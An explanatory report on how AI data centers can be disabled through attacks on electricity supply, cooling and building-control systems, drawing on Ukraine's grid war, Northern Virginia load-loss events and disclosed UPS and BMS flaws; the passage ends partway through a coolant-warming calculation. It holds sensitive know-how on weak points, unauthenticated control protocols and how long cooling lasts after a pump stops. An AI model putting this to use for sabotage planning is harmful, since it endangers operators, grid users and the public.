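# Sabotage, kinetic attack and military targeting of AI data centers

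## What an AI data center depends on, and the ways it can be disabled

An AI data center is a building or campus whose main electrical load is the chips that train or run artificial-intelligence models. Sabotage means deliberately disabling or degrading the site or the work done there. An attacker may do this secretly or openly, by breaking into control software, setting a fire, or sending a drone or missile (a kinetic attack, in military language).

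Physical attacks on data centers of any kind used to be rare, but two wars have made them more common. *Physical security outside of the data center, inside the white space*, a trade-press article from Mission Critical, counts only five reported incidents of sabotage or equipment theft between 2006 and 2016. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), gives a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026. The rise is clearest in the Middle East, where Iran struck Amazon sites, and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Many data centers sell ordinary cloud services to banks and shops, so applying evidence from these strikes to a campus built for AI training relies partly on analogy.

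The largest AI campuses now use electricity on the scale of cities. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the largest one running in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The New Carlisle figure is an estimate of capacity rather than measured use, and Epoch AI says about four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figure also excludes cooling, and applying Epoch AI's default peak multiplier for an Amazon site, 1.2, would bring the whole campus to roughly 1,240 MW.

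### Electricity, from the grid to the chip

A site that draws 100 MW or more needs its own substation and a connection to the high-voltage transmission grid, according to *Data Center Power*, from the engineering society IEEE. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (cabinets of breakers that can isolate a faulty circuit) divides the supply. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in training clusters, describes how power then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to distribution units that serve a floor or a row, and on to the racks that hold the servers. The voltage falls from about 13,800 volts at the utility connection to about one volt at the processor.

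The UPS is a bank of batteries and the electronics that switch them on. Conventional units respond in under 20 milliseconds, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage. The servers therefore keep running when the grid fails. The batteries last minutes, and in that time an automatic transfer switch has to move the site onto its generators, which can run for as long as someone keeps refueling them.

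This arrangement was tested on a large scale on July 22, 2026, when numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line, removing about 3,000 MW of demand from the grid. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that frequency jumped rapidly across the whole eastern grid and that existing controls took longer than usual to return it to normal. Data centers can therefore keep computing after their grid supply is cut if the batteries, switch and generators each work in turn, but the cut can still disturb the grid for other users for a few minutes.

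### Heat, from the chip to the outside air

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and AI racks concentrate that heat in a small space. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate of up to 130 kilowatts for a next-generation rack, nearly 19 times the 2021 level. Air cooling cannot easily remove that much heat, so builders bring liquid to the chips.

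*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how heat moves through the cooling system. Pumps push coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. The coolant then passes its heat, through a heat exchanger, to a separate loop of water that serves the building. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves the heat from this water into an outdoor loop, which leads to a cooling tower. There, part of the water evaporates and carries the heat into the air.

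Some newer designs omit the chiller. If the racks can take coolant at 45 °C, a "dry" cooler, which works like a large car radiator with fans, can provide all the cooling whenever the outside air is at 40 °C or below. A site with dry coolers needs water mainly to fill its loops once, whereas one with cooling towers needs a steady supply.

Both designs need electricity for their pumps and fans, so a power failure also stops the cooling unless the backup supply covers them. A rack that loses coolant flow while at full power must shut down quickly or be ruined. If the owner has installed thermal storage, such as a tank of chilled water, it can cover a gap in cooling of minutes to hours.

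Computers run nearly all of this equipment. A building management system (BMS) reads temperatures and sets pumps, chillers and fans. Other controllers supervise the UPS and operate breakers, and fire suppression and door locks have their own electronics. An intrusion that stops a pump or opens a breaker through such software is a cyber-physical attack. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), the former White House cyber official Anthony Ferrante says that people overlook this layer and that compromising it could shut down every computer in a building. Ferrante works for a consultancy that sells security advice, but TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* describes flaws that researchers found in equipment from two large suppliers, Trane and Vertiv, which fixed them before publication. The same article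 says that a hijacked air-conditioning controller could trigger the servers' automatic shutdown, which is designed to protect the hardware, so such an attack would not necessarily destroy it.

### Training runs and checkpoints

A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model. It repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, an enormous set of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. A large run can occupy thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips) for weeks or months (Kim, Kim and Kim, *Leto*, 2026).

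The GPUs work in synchronized steps. In each step, every GPU processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the parameters should change. The GPUs then combine their results, update the parameters and start the next step. At the scale of Meta's largest clusters, a step takes about 20 seconds. Because the next step can't start without results from every GPU, one failed GPU leaves all the others idle.

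Training runs recover from such failures using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state. A checkpoint contains the parameters and the running totals that the training algorithm uses to decide its next adjustment. After a failure, the software finds a replacement for the broken machine, reconnects the GPUs, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. In one test by Kim and colleagues on 64 GPUs, with the checkpoint held in memory and a spare machine standing by, recovery took 88 seconds, including 53 seconds spent repeating lost work.

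Failures constantly interrupt training on large clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Meta researchers, puts the failure rate at that size at one every 18 minutes, with each restart taking up to ten minutes. A ten-minute restart leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. The researchers split the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each training its own copy of the model on different data and regularly exchanging results with the others. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

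Meta's figures show that ordinary breakdowns stop a training run of this size several times an hour, and the operators have software ready to restart it. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Government's warning that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training. An attacker who wants to cause lasting delay has to take away something the restart needs, such as the power, the cooling, a large share of the chips, or the checkpoints.

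### Disabling a site compared with stealing from it

Most writing on data center security has focused on theft. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a thief who gets a model's weights (its trained parameters) can reproduce the model more easily and cheaply. The thief has to get into the machines that hold the weights and copy out a large volume of data. A saboteur may not need to do either. The substation and the cooling plant contain no secrets, and a saboteur can wreck them without touching the computers.

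Theft and disablement also differ in how soon the victim notices and how much the victim can recover. North Korean hackers took about 235 gigabytes of classified files from a South Korean military data center in 2016, according to War on the Rocks. Copying files does not remove them, so the victim of such a theft can go on working for months without noticing. A server hall shutting down is obvious within seconds. An exception is when an attacker tampers with a training run so that the chips keep working but the model comes out worse. The owner of a disabled site can usually restore much of it, given time and money, but the victim of a theft cannot make the stolen information secret again.

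How much the owner can restore depends on what the attack destroyed. Four depths of harm are worth keeping apart:

1. Interruption: the work stops but the equipment is intact, and computing resumes once someone restores power, cooling or control. This typically takes minutes to days.
2. Loss of capacity: some of the power equipment, cooling plant or building is out of use until crews repair or rebuild it. The chips may be unharmed and still have nothing to run on.
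3. Loss of data: the attack destroys the only copy of something, which could be a customer's records or a run's checkpoints.
4. Loss of scarce hardware: the attack destroys equipment, above all AI chips, that the owner cannot readily buy again.

The two deepest kinds both occurred in 2026. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations that October, reports that Amazon's cloud business gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only at two of its damaged Gulf sites. Most customers recovered because they had copies elsewhere or could still make them. The Russian internet company Yandex, whose data centers Ukrainian drones hit, ran its supercomputers on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. An American firm could replace chips of that age far more easily, so a fire that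 would only reduce its capacity can deprive a Russian firm of scarce hardware.

One attack can also cause several kinds of harm, and not always in the order listed. A fire in a data hall may destroy chips without any loss of data if the files are also stored on another continent. An attack can also cause damage indirectly, as at the Gulf sites, where fire-suppression systems added water damage to the damage from the drones.

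### Who attacks

Criminals and activists have the fewest means. A criminal who wants a ransom also has a reason to avoid disabling the site permanently, since a victim who cannot get it back has little reason to pay. Activists may not care whether the site recovers, and anger at data center construction has already led to isolated violence. Bloomberg Government reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local project. But that attack targeted a person, and disabling a guarded site would be much harder.

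Covert state services have more money and patience, and they want to be able to deny their involvement. On October 18, 2026, reports emerged from Vilnius of an attempted arson at a data center, and some in Lithuania said Russia had commissioned it. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service. If the accusation is right, the case shows that the categories of attacker can overlap, because a state that hires local arsonists is using criminal methods, and investigators may never prove the link.

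Armed forces at war can inflict all four depths of harm, and they often want the victim to know who did it. Their main constraints are geography and the fear of escalation. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars observe in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. For the campuses that train the leading models, covert sabotage therefore looks like the more immediate danger in peacetime, while sites in the Gulf or Ukraine already face the threat of missiles.

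### Size, fixed location and coupled systems

Martin attributes the exposure of data centers to their size, fixed locations and integrated systems. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, but initial plans for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles, an area that would be hard to shield. Size can also make a campus harder to disable, since a drone that burns out one of twenty halls leaves the other nineteen intact. Whether those halls can keep running depends largely on how far they share a substation, cooling plant or control network with the damaged one.

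The argument from fixed location seems stronger. Martin contrasts data centers with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. A data center can't be moved, is usually above ground, and is easy to locate. Epoch AI compiles its rankings from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, which an attacker could also consult. Replacing a data center is also slow compared with how fast the industry grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), the largest take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures. If that pace held, an owner who spent two years rebuilding a destroyed record-holder to its old design would finish with about a tenth of the capacity of the new record-holder.

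The coupling between a data center's systems is harder to see from outside. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should judge reliability for the whole connected system, because the chips, converters, batteries, protective switches and grid all affect one another. *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how even saving a checkpoint makes the entire facility's power draw swing abruptly, and *EasyRider* adds that conventional UPS systems are not built to smooth swings that last for seconds. Operators must also coordinate the settings of the UPS, rack power supplies, transfer switches and generators, or the site may disconnect from the grid during a disturbance that it could have ridden out (EPRI Journal, 2026). A fault in one place can therefore have effects far beyond it. If the pumps in one hall stop,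 its racks shut down, the training run that spans the campus halts, and the grid loses a large part of a city-sized load almost at once.

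## Attacks on the electricity supply

Cutting off the electricity is the most obvious way to stop an AI data center, but by itself it usually causes only an interruption, the mildest kind of harm. An attack does lasting harm when it destroys equipment that takes months or years to replace, mainly large transformers, or when the attacker can strike again faster than crews can make repairs. Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid has done both, so most of the useful evidence comes from that campaign.

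### When the grid supply fails

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid. After a disturbance in 2024, it asked data center owners how their equipment behaves in the first moments of a fault. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, that depends on the type of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Some sites use central battery units of 2 to 5 MW, and others spread the batteries across the racks in units of 3 or 4 kW. Battery systems usually return the load to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS stores energy in a flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. A site with rotary units normally stays on diesel until someone switches it back by hand.

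In a longer outage, the generators have to synchronize with one another before they take over. A large diesel unit produces two or three megawatts, so a gigawatt campus with full backup needs several hundred of them. At a typical 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of load burns about 70,000 gallons an hour, or nearly 190 tanker loads a day. On-site tanks commonly hold enough fuel for a day or two. After that, the campus depends on trucks, roads and a fuel depot, and in a regional blackout it competes with hospitals and waterworks for diesel.

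If a UPS unit fails, the servers it powers stop at once and the training run falls back to its last checkpoint. If the generators fail to start, the batteries supply power for a few minutes, normally enough to save a fresh checkpoint and shut the machines down in an orderly way. If fuel runs short, the operators have hours of warning. The chips should survive any of these failures, provided the coolant keeps flowing while they draw power.

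Some builders rely on checkpoints instead of generators for the training halls, and provide backup power only for the storage, network and controls. This saves a lot of money, but a power cut then stops the training run for at least as long as the outage lasts.

### Gas turbines and batteries on site

Some new campuses have their own gas turbines, often because a grid connection takes years to get. A campus that runs on its own turbines can keep operating if a transmission line is damaged, but it depends on its gas pipeline. A gigawatt of ordinary turbines burns roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, far too much to store beside the building, so the gas has to arrive continuously, perhaps through a single pipe. Turbines that can also burn diesel reduce this dependence, but they require large fuel tanks.

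A campus that generates its own power from gas can still depend on the grid, because the gas supply may need grid electricity. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped equipment at gas wells and processing plants, and the resulting gas shortage took more power stations offline.

Ukraine's experience with gas is more encouraging. Russia disabled over half of the country's gas production capacity, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026), and the government imported 4.6 billion cubic meters. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that Ukraine still ended the heating season with larger gas reserves than in earlier war years. But Ukraine's national network has several import routes and large underground stores, which a campus at the end of one branch line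 lacks.

Other developers build next to an existing power station. Damage to that plant, or to the switchyard between it and the campus, can shut down the whole campus. A backup grid connection helps only if the grid operator has set aside enough capacity for the full load. A wrecked turbine would also be slow to replace. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large gas turbines, had orders and reservations into 2029.

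Large batteries can keep a campus running only through a short outage. Supplying a gigawatt campus for four hours takes 4,000 megawatt-hours of storage, which would be among the largest battery installations in the world. Batteries are probably more valuable for smoothing swings in the campus's demand, which a site without a grid connection has to absorb by itself. They are also a fire hazard. In September 2025, a fire that started in UPS batteries at a South Korean government data center took 647 public services offline.

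### Gunfire and arson

On April 16, 2013, unknown attackers cut communication cables near the Metcalf substation in California and then fired rifles at the site, damaging 17 transformers. Repairs took 27 days and cost about $15 million, but the utility avoided a large blackout by rerouting power. On December 3, 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for four days. The outcomes differed mainly because the utility in Moore County did not have enough other routes for the power.

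On September 9, 2025, arsonists burned cables at two pylons in southeast Berlin, cutting off about 50,000 customers. These included a technology park, which was named as the target in a letter claiming responsibility. Full restoration took about 60 hours. On January 3, 2026, an arson attack on a cable bridge in the southwest of the city cut off about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses in freezing weather. The last of them got power back on January 7. In a letter claiming responsibility for the January fire, the far-left Vulkangruppe complained about fossil fuels and AI's electricity demand.

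The outages in Moore County and Berlin lasted between two and a half and four days. A site with working generators and a reliable fuel contract could keep running through an outage of that length. A training hall without generators would stop, and a hundred-day training run would lose up to 4 percent of its time. Such an attack seems unlikely to decide a race between companies or states unless the attackers could repeat it many times.

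### Replacing a transformer

Crews can lay or splice new cable in days, but a destroyed transformer can take years to replace. The large ones weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build them to order. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American lead time at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid.

Ukraine has sometimes waited less time for equipment. In Ukrinform's *Expert on Ukraine’s power system after Russian strikes*, an analyst said delivery of a single transformer from Austria or Germany takes up to four months, and the Kyiv Independent reports that certain energy equipment takes as long as a year to produce. These figures aren't directly comparable with the American ones, because the equipment may differ in size and a unit that already exists or has a place in a factory's queue arrives much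 sooner than a new order.

The number of spare transformers probably matters more to a campus owner than the average lead time. A site that draws 1,000 MW and has five 250 MW transformers could still run at full power after losing one, but losing three would halve its capacity until replacements arrived. A rich AI company could outbid other buyers or take a transformer meant for its next campus, though the second option would shift part of the delay to that campus.

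### Cyberattacks on the grid

Hackers have cut power to the public several times, and the best-documented cases are in Ukraine. On December 23, 2015, intruders took remote control of systems at three regional distribution companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also erased data on the companies' computers and interfered with backup power in the control rooms. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring supply within about six hours. On December 17, 2016, malware written specifically for grid equipment cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. Western governments attribute both attacks to Russian military intelligence.

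Later attempts have not caused longer blackouts. In October 2022 the same hackers tripped breakers at a Ukrainian substation during a wave of missile strikes, according to the security company Mandiant. Because the two attacks coincided, it is difficult to tell how much of the disruption the hackers caused. On December 29, 2025, intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heating plant that serves almost half a million people. The grid operator lost its remote link to the farms, but they kept generating electricity. Investigators blamed Russian state hackers but disagreed about which group was responsible.

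The blackouts caused by cyberattacks in Ukraine lasted only hours because the attackers switched breakers off without damaging them, so operators could switch them back on. An AI data center with working backup power could keep running through a similar outage. The 2015 attackers also tried to interfere with backup power, which is more worrying because the combination could turn a short grid outage into a data center shutdown. An intrusion that made equipment damage itself would also cause a longer outage, but no publicly known attack on a grid has destroyed a large transformer that way.

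### Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power system

Russia began striking the Ukrainian power system systematically in October 2022. In the first winter it concentrated on the transmission network, and according to a 2023 United Nations assessment, 42 of 94 key high-voltage transformers were damaged or destroyed. In the spring of 2024 Russia turned to power stations and disabled about 9 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, equal to roughly half of peak winter demand. Ukraine restored part of that capacity, and the strikes intensified again in the autumn of 2025.

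Over three months that autumn, Russia damaged 8 GW of generation and repair crews restored about half of it, according to a deputy energy minister quoted by dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site. Russia also destroyed about 60 transformers in one month. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) put the damage since October 2025 at more than 9 GW by early March, with 3.5 GW partly restored. A month later, the restored total was 4 GW. By June, the ministry planned to have 6.2 GW back before the next heating season, according to Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*. Even if the ministry met that target, nearly a third of the lost capacity would still be missing when the season began.

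These totals do not show the constant cycle of damage and repair. In its January outlook, the energy research group Green Deal Ukraina (2026) estimated that repairs had added a net 1.4 GW over the previous month, despite continuing attacks. In a later review, the group put the conventional capacity operating that winter at 10.5 to 12 GW, against peak demand of about 18 GW. Outages across the country's regions averaged almost 12 hours on February 8, 2026, and fell below two hours a day by early March. The grid was badly short of power for months but never collapsed.

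The autumn of 2026 has been worse. The Ukrainian journalists Holovinskyi, Harasym and Lytvynov (2026), in *Як Росія намагається зруйнувати енергосистему України*, counted 76 strikes on energy sites in August, 93 in September and 227 in October. Russia hit some sites repeatedly, notably substations, and targeted even smaller substations and power lines. A missile used to cost more than a small substation was worth, but cheap drones have made these smaller targets worth attacking, especially jet-powered drones, which are harder to shoot down. A shortage of interceptors has also left the large power stations more exposed to ballistic missiles.

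ForUA's *Російські атаки пошкодили понад 800 одиниць обладнання на енергооб’єктах* (2026) reports that Russian attacks since September had damaged more than 800 pieces of equipment, according to figures Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal gave on October 30. About 350 of them were beyond recovery.

#### Shields around transformers

Ukraine protects its substations at three levels. The first uses wire cages filled with stone, or large sandbags, to stop fragments from a nearby explosion. The second is a reinforced concrete structure around the transformer, meant to withstand a direct hit from an attack drone. The third is meant to protect against missiles, but it is heavier and far more expensive, and Ukraine has built little of it.

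By the end of October 2026, 235 transformers had second-level protection. Shmyhal said that a ballistic missile had struck a protected object only once, despite the large number of ballistic attacks. This is hard to interpret because he did not say how many missiles Russia had aimed at protected transformers. Russian planners can see the concrete and may choose other targets. Shmyhal had also made strong claims for the structures in August, but experts interviewed by Dunina (2026) in *Иллюзия защиты* ("The illusion of protection") disputed that they could stop missiles. *Шмигаль попередив про складну зиму*, from the same month, reports the more modest benefit that the engineers' protection speeds up repair.

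The other weakness is limited coverage. Only a third of Ukraine's transformers had shields in mid-November, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*, and an attacker with hundreds of drones can strike the rest one by one. Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* still lists the protection among the reasons the system survived the previous winter, but notes that it was imperfect and that its construction was tied to a major corruption case. Concrete probably works well against fragments and drones, works poorly or unpredictably against missiles, and pushes attackers toward unprotected equipment.

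#### Repair from spares

Ukraine has kept its grid alive mainly by repairing it quickly. Crews patch what they can within days, strip parts from other power stations and look for transformers and turbines all over Europe. By April 2026 more than 14,000 energy workers had taken part, and over 40 countries had sent equipment, much of which Ukraine stores in hubs. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine restores a third of its power generation capacity* (2026) reports that the hubs had received about 1,700 tonnes of equipment and sent out more than 3,300 tonnes, so they must have drawn down earlier stocks.

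Repeated Russian strikes have strained Ukraine's ability to repair its power grid. Around Kyiv in November, repairs took four days while strikes continued. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Russian forces were hitting equipment again before crews had finished repairing it. By November 25, outages in some regions lasted up to 16 hours a day, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026). On December 4, the grid operator extended round-the-clock outage schedules to most regions. The energy minister said that Russia was now targeting repair crews, according to *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026).

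### How far this applies to a gigawatt campus

Substations matter to AI data centers too. Holovinskyi and colleagues explain that engineers who lose a substation try to move its customers to other lines, and that some homes lose power if those lines can't take the extra load. A gigawatt campus is about the hardest customer to move, because local distribution lines can't carry its load. It needs another high-voltage connection with a lot of spare capacity, which makes it more vulnerable to losing a substation than the city next to it.

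A training campus also copes less well with rationed electricity than people do. A national grid can ration power by giving each district a few hours in turn, and people manage to adapt, though miserably. If a campus without backup power got the 16-hour outages of November 2026, it would have electricity for a third of the day, and its training run would progress at a third of its normal speed at best. A steady third of its normal supply would be better, because the campus could keep fewer chips running without constant restarts.

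A campus's transformers are easier to protect than Ukraine's, because a campus may have ten in one yard while Ukraine has to shield hundreds across the country. Surrounding ten transformers with concrete and storing two spares elsewhere is a small expense for a project that costs tens of billions of dollars. But the campus also depends on the utility's nearby substation, whose owner may have less money and less interest in protecting it.

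Peacetime attacks are unlikely to match the intensity of the campaign against Ukraine's grid. Ukraine's long outages come from hundreds of strikes a month by an army that can return to the same target. A covert saboteur in Indiana or Inner Mongolia might get one attempt before guards, police and investigators make a second much riskier. The Metcalf and Berlin attacks are therefore better guides to what such a saboteur could do than the strikes on Kyiv. Damage to cables could cut power for days, and the outage could be much longer if several transformers burn and the owner has no spares. A private owner would lack Ukraine's 14,000 repair workers and the coalition sending it parts, but would normally be repairing a single site that was no longer under attack.

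### When data centers leave the grid suddenly

The grid's stability also depends on data centers. A grid has to match generation to demand at every moment. Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but they have much less experience with the sudden loss of a very large customer. When that happens, frequency rises because generation exceeds load, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

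On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. The line's automatic controls tried several times to restore it, and each attempt caused another brief voltage dip in Northern Virginia. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers. Their own protection systems, not utility equipment, had disconnected them and switched them to backup power at about 60 separate points ranging from 2 to 85 MW, according to Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*.

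Most of the loss came from automatic controls that no one running the grid had planned for. At some data centers, these controls count voltage dips and, if enough occur within a short time, switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW therefore stayed off the grid for hours, even though each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second. NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level, but warned that the risk would grow with the industry.

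Two years later, on July 22, 2026, the loss was more than twice as large. It came in two waves, and the 3,000 MW figure given earlier matches only the first. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for the grid operator PJM, put the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such transfer PJM has seen. Utility Dive reported that this was about 3.8 percent of PJM's total load. The local utility Dominion's preliminary findings were that a conductor had pulled free of its sleeve, apparently after badly tightened bolts let it overheat. Voltage rose when the first data centers disconnected, and about a minute later the high voltage caused roughly 1,100 MW more to disconnect. One data center also fed current back into the faulty line.

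PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, against a standard of 30, and the data centers reconnected within half an hour. But the second wave shows that when one group of sites disconnects to protect itself, it can disturb neighboring sites enough that they disconnect too. Deliberate damage to a line near a cluster could start the same sequence. Loose bolts were enough to start it in 2026, so it is more useful for a grid operator to work out how much load one fault can remove, whatever its cause.

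NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) records numerous sudden drops in data center load since 2022 that planning studies had failed to predict. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), its third-ever alert at the highest level. The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data on UPS settings, testing new data centers before they open, and setting up direct communication with data center operators. The companies had to report on their progress, but they face no penalty for ignoring the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) points out that these load drops happen within seconds, which leaves little time to intervene as they occur.

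On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit binding reliability standards for computational loads by the end of the year (FERC, 2026, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*). The draft that passed NERC's final ballot in October covers computing sites of 50 MW or more with connections of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

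PJM said in August that this first set of standards would cover connection requirements and modeling data. It would not set how deep a voltage dip a data center must tolerate before it may disconnect, and PJM expected a rule on that in 2027. Owners have some reason to resist a strict rule, because disconnecting early protects their servers and costs them little more than diesel, while everyone else on the grid has to deal with the disturbance.

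## Attacks through cooling and building control systems

Generators can keep an AI data center running when the grid fails, but not when an intruder uses the control software to stop the cooling pumps. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone shutting down an AI data center this way. The evidence on what such an attack could do comes from an attack on a Ukrainian heating company, accidents at ordinary data centers, and laboratory research.

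### How a building management system works

The lowest layer of a building management system (BMS) contains temperature, pressure and flow sensors, and the valves, pumps and fans that move heat out of the building. Each group of these devices connects to a controller, a small computer that repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the readings with a target (the setpoint), and opens a valve or speeds up a pump to close the gap. The controllers report to a supervisory server, where operators monitor the whole plant, change setpoints and receive alarms. If that server fails, the controllers normally keep the cooling running on their last settings, but staff can no longer monitor it on screen.

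Outside companies often have access too, because equipment suppliers maintain chillers and UPS units remotely. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, reports that many control systems depend on web consoles and internet connections for support and updates. Some of this equipment is more than ten years old. According to TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface*, facilities teams often install it without involving the IT department and connect it through an ordinary business internet line. Equipment connected this way is outside the firewalls that protect the servers.

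The two most common protocols that the controllers use to exchange messages are Modbus, which dates from 1979, and BACnet, which dates from the late 1980s. Engineers designed both for closed networks on which every machine belonged to the owner. A Modbus message contains a device's address, a code for "read" or "write", and the value to be read or changed, but no password or signature. The controller carries out any correctly formatted message because it can't tell the operator's workstation from an intruder's laptop. Most BACnet installations have the same weakness. Newer versions of both protocols use digital certificates to check the sender, but owners keep controllers for 15 or 20 years, and many old ones can't run the new versions.

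Two recent surveys tried to measure how exposed this equipment is. *State of CPS Security*, by Claroty, a company that sells protection for such systems, covers more than 750,000 devices at some of the world's largest data centers. It found that 88 percent of BMS devices used insecure protocols and 40 percent had outdated firmware (built-in software). Less than 1 percent of the cooling, power and building equipment was directly reachable from the internet, but 18 percent was "one hop away", meaning it communicated with another system that had a risky internet connection. That share was about a third for cooling equipment and 41 percent for the units that distribute power to racks. The one-hop figures count possible routes of attack, and an intruder who took over the connected system might still fail to control the equipment.

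The other survey is weaker evidence. TrendAI used a search engine for internet-connected devices to look for controllers within a kilometer of 1,063 American data centers, and found 6,300. But the device locations are rough, because internet providers register blocks of addresses to a city center or regional office. 92 percent of the devices fell into 15 clusters near city centers. Many may belong to offices and shops, and TrendAI acknowledges that it can't tie the devices to particular buildings. It also reports that 13.1 percent of data centers permitted since 2021 had exposed controllers nearby, compared with 4.9 percent of those from before 2010, and suggests that hurried construction may be to blame. Given the rough locations, the difference could simply reflect where the newer sites are. The 16 devices from Vertiv and its Liebert brand are more telling, because both specialize in data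 center cooling and power equipment.

### Flaws in backup power products

In March 2022, the security company Armis disclosed three flaws, together called TLStorm, in Smart-UPS, a line of networked battery units from the Schneider Electric subsidiary APC. Two concerned the encrypted connection between the units and Schneider's cloud service. The third let the units accept new firmware without properly checking that it came from the manufacturer. An attacker could install altered firmware over the internet. In the laboratory, Armis researchers used the flaws to make a unit burn out.

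Schneider issued patches, and neither company knew of anyone exploiting the flaws, according to Armis (2022). Armis also advised owners to change default passwords and to let the units communicate only with a few management machines. TLStorm let attackers physically damage power equipment through software, whereas most attacks only switch it off. But Smart-UPS units typically serve server rooms and single racks. The central units at a large AI campus are different products, and the experiment does not show they have the same weakness.

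The following year, researchers at another security company, Trellix, found nine flaws in products for managing data center power. *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers* describes four in CyberPower's management software and five in a Dataprobe power distribution unit, which lets administrators switch equipment off from a web page. An attacker could combine flaws to get past the login and take full control, then turn off the servers using the product's normal functions. Both manufacturers released fixes, and Trellix found no malicious use of the flaws.

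Hackers have interfered with a real UPS at least once. Before the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, Russian hackers broke into the UPS of a communications center, according to a white paper from the National Academies. In April 2026, the pro-Russian group Killnet said it had access to 120,000 UPS units on 6,000 networks, after a reported attack on a French data center and the power supplier Alpha Technologies. Claroty relays a report that the attackers took energy and monitoring data, but it mentions no outage. Killnet's claim is harder to assess because hacktivists have an interest in exaggerating, and being able to see a unit's status doesn't necessarily mean being able to turn it off.

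### How quickly the coolant warms up

If the cooling plant stops while the chips keep running, their heat goes into the coolant. The coolant then warms at a rate of

warming rate = P / (m × c)

where P is the heat in watts, m is the mass of coolant in kilograms, and c is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. For water, c is about 4,186 joules. Suppose a group of racks produces 1 MW of heat and its loop holds 2,000 kg of water. The water warms by 1,000,000 / (2,000 × 4,186), or about 0.12 °C, every second. If it can warm by 20 °C before the chips get too hot, the margin lasts about 167 seconds, which is less than three minutes.

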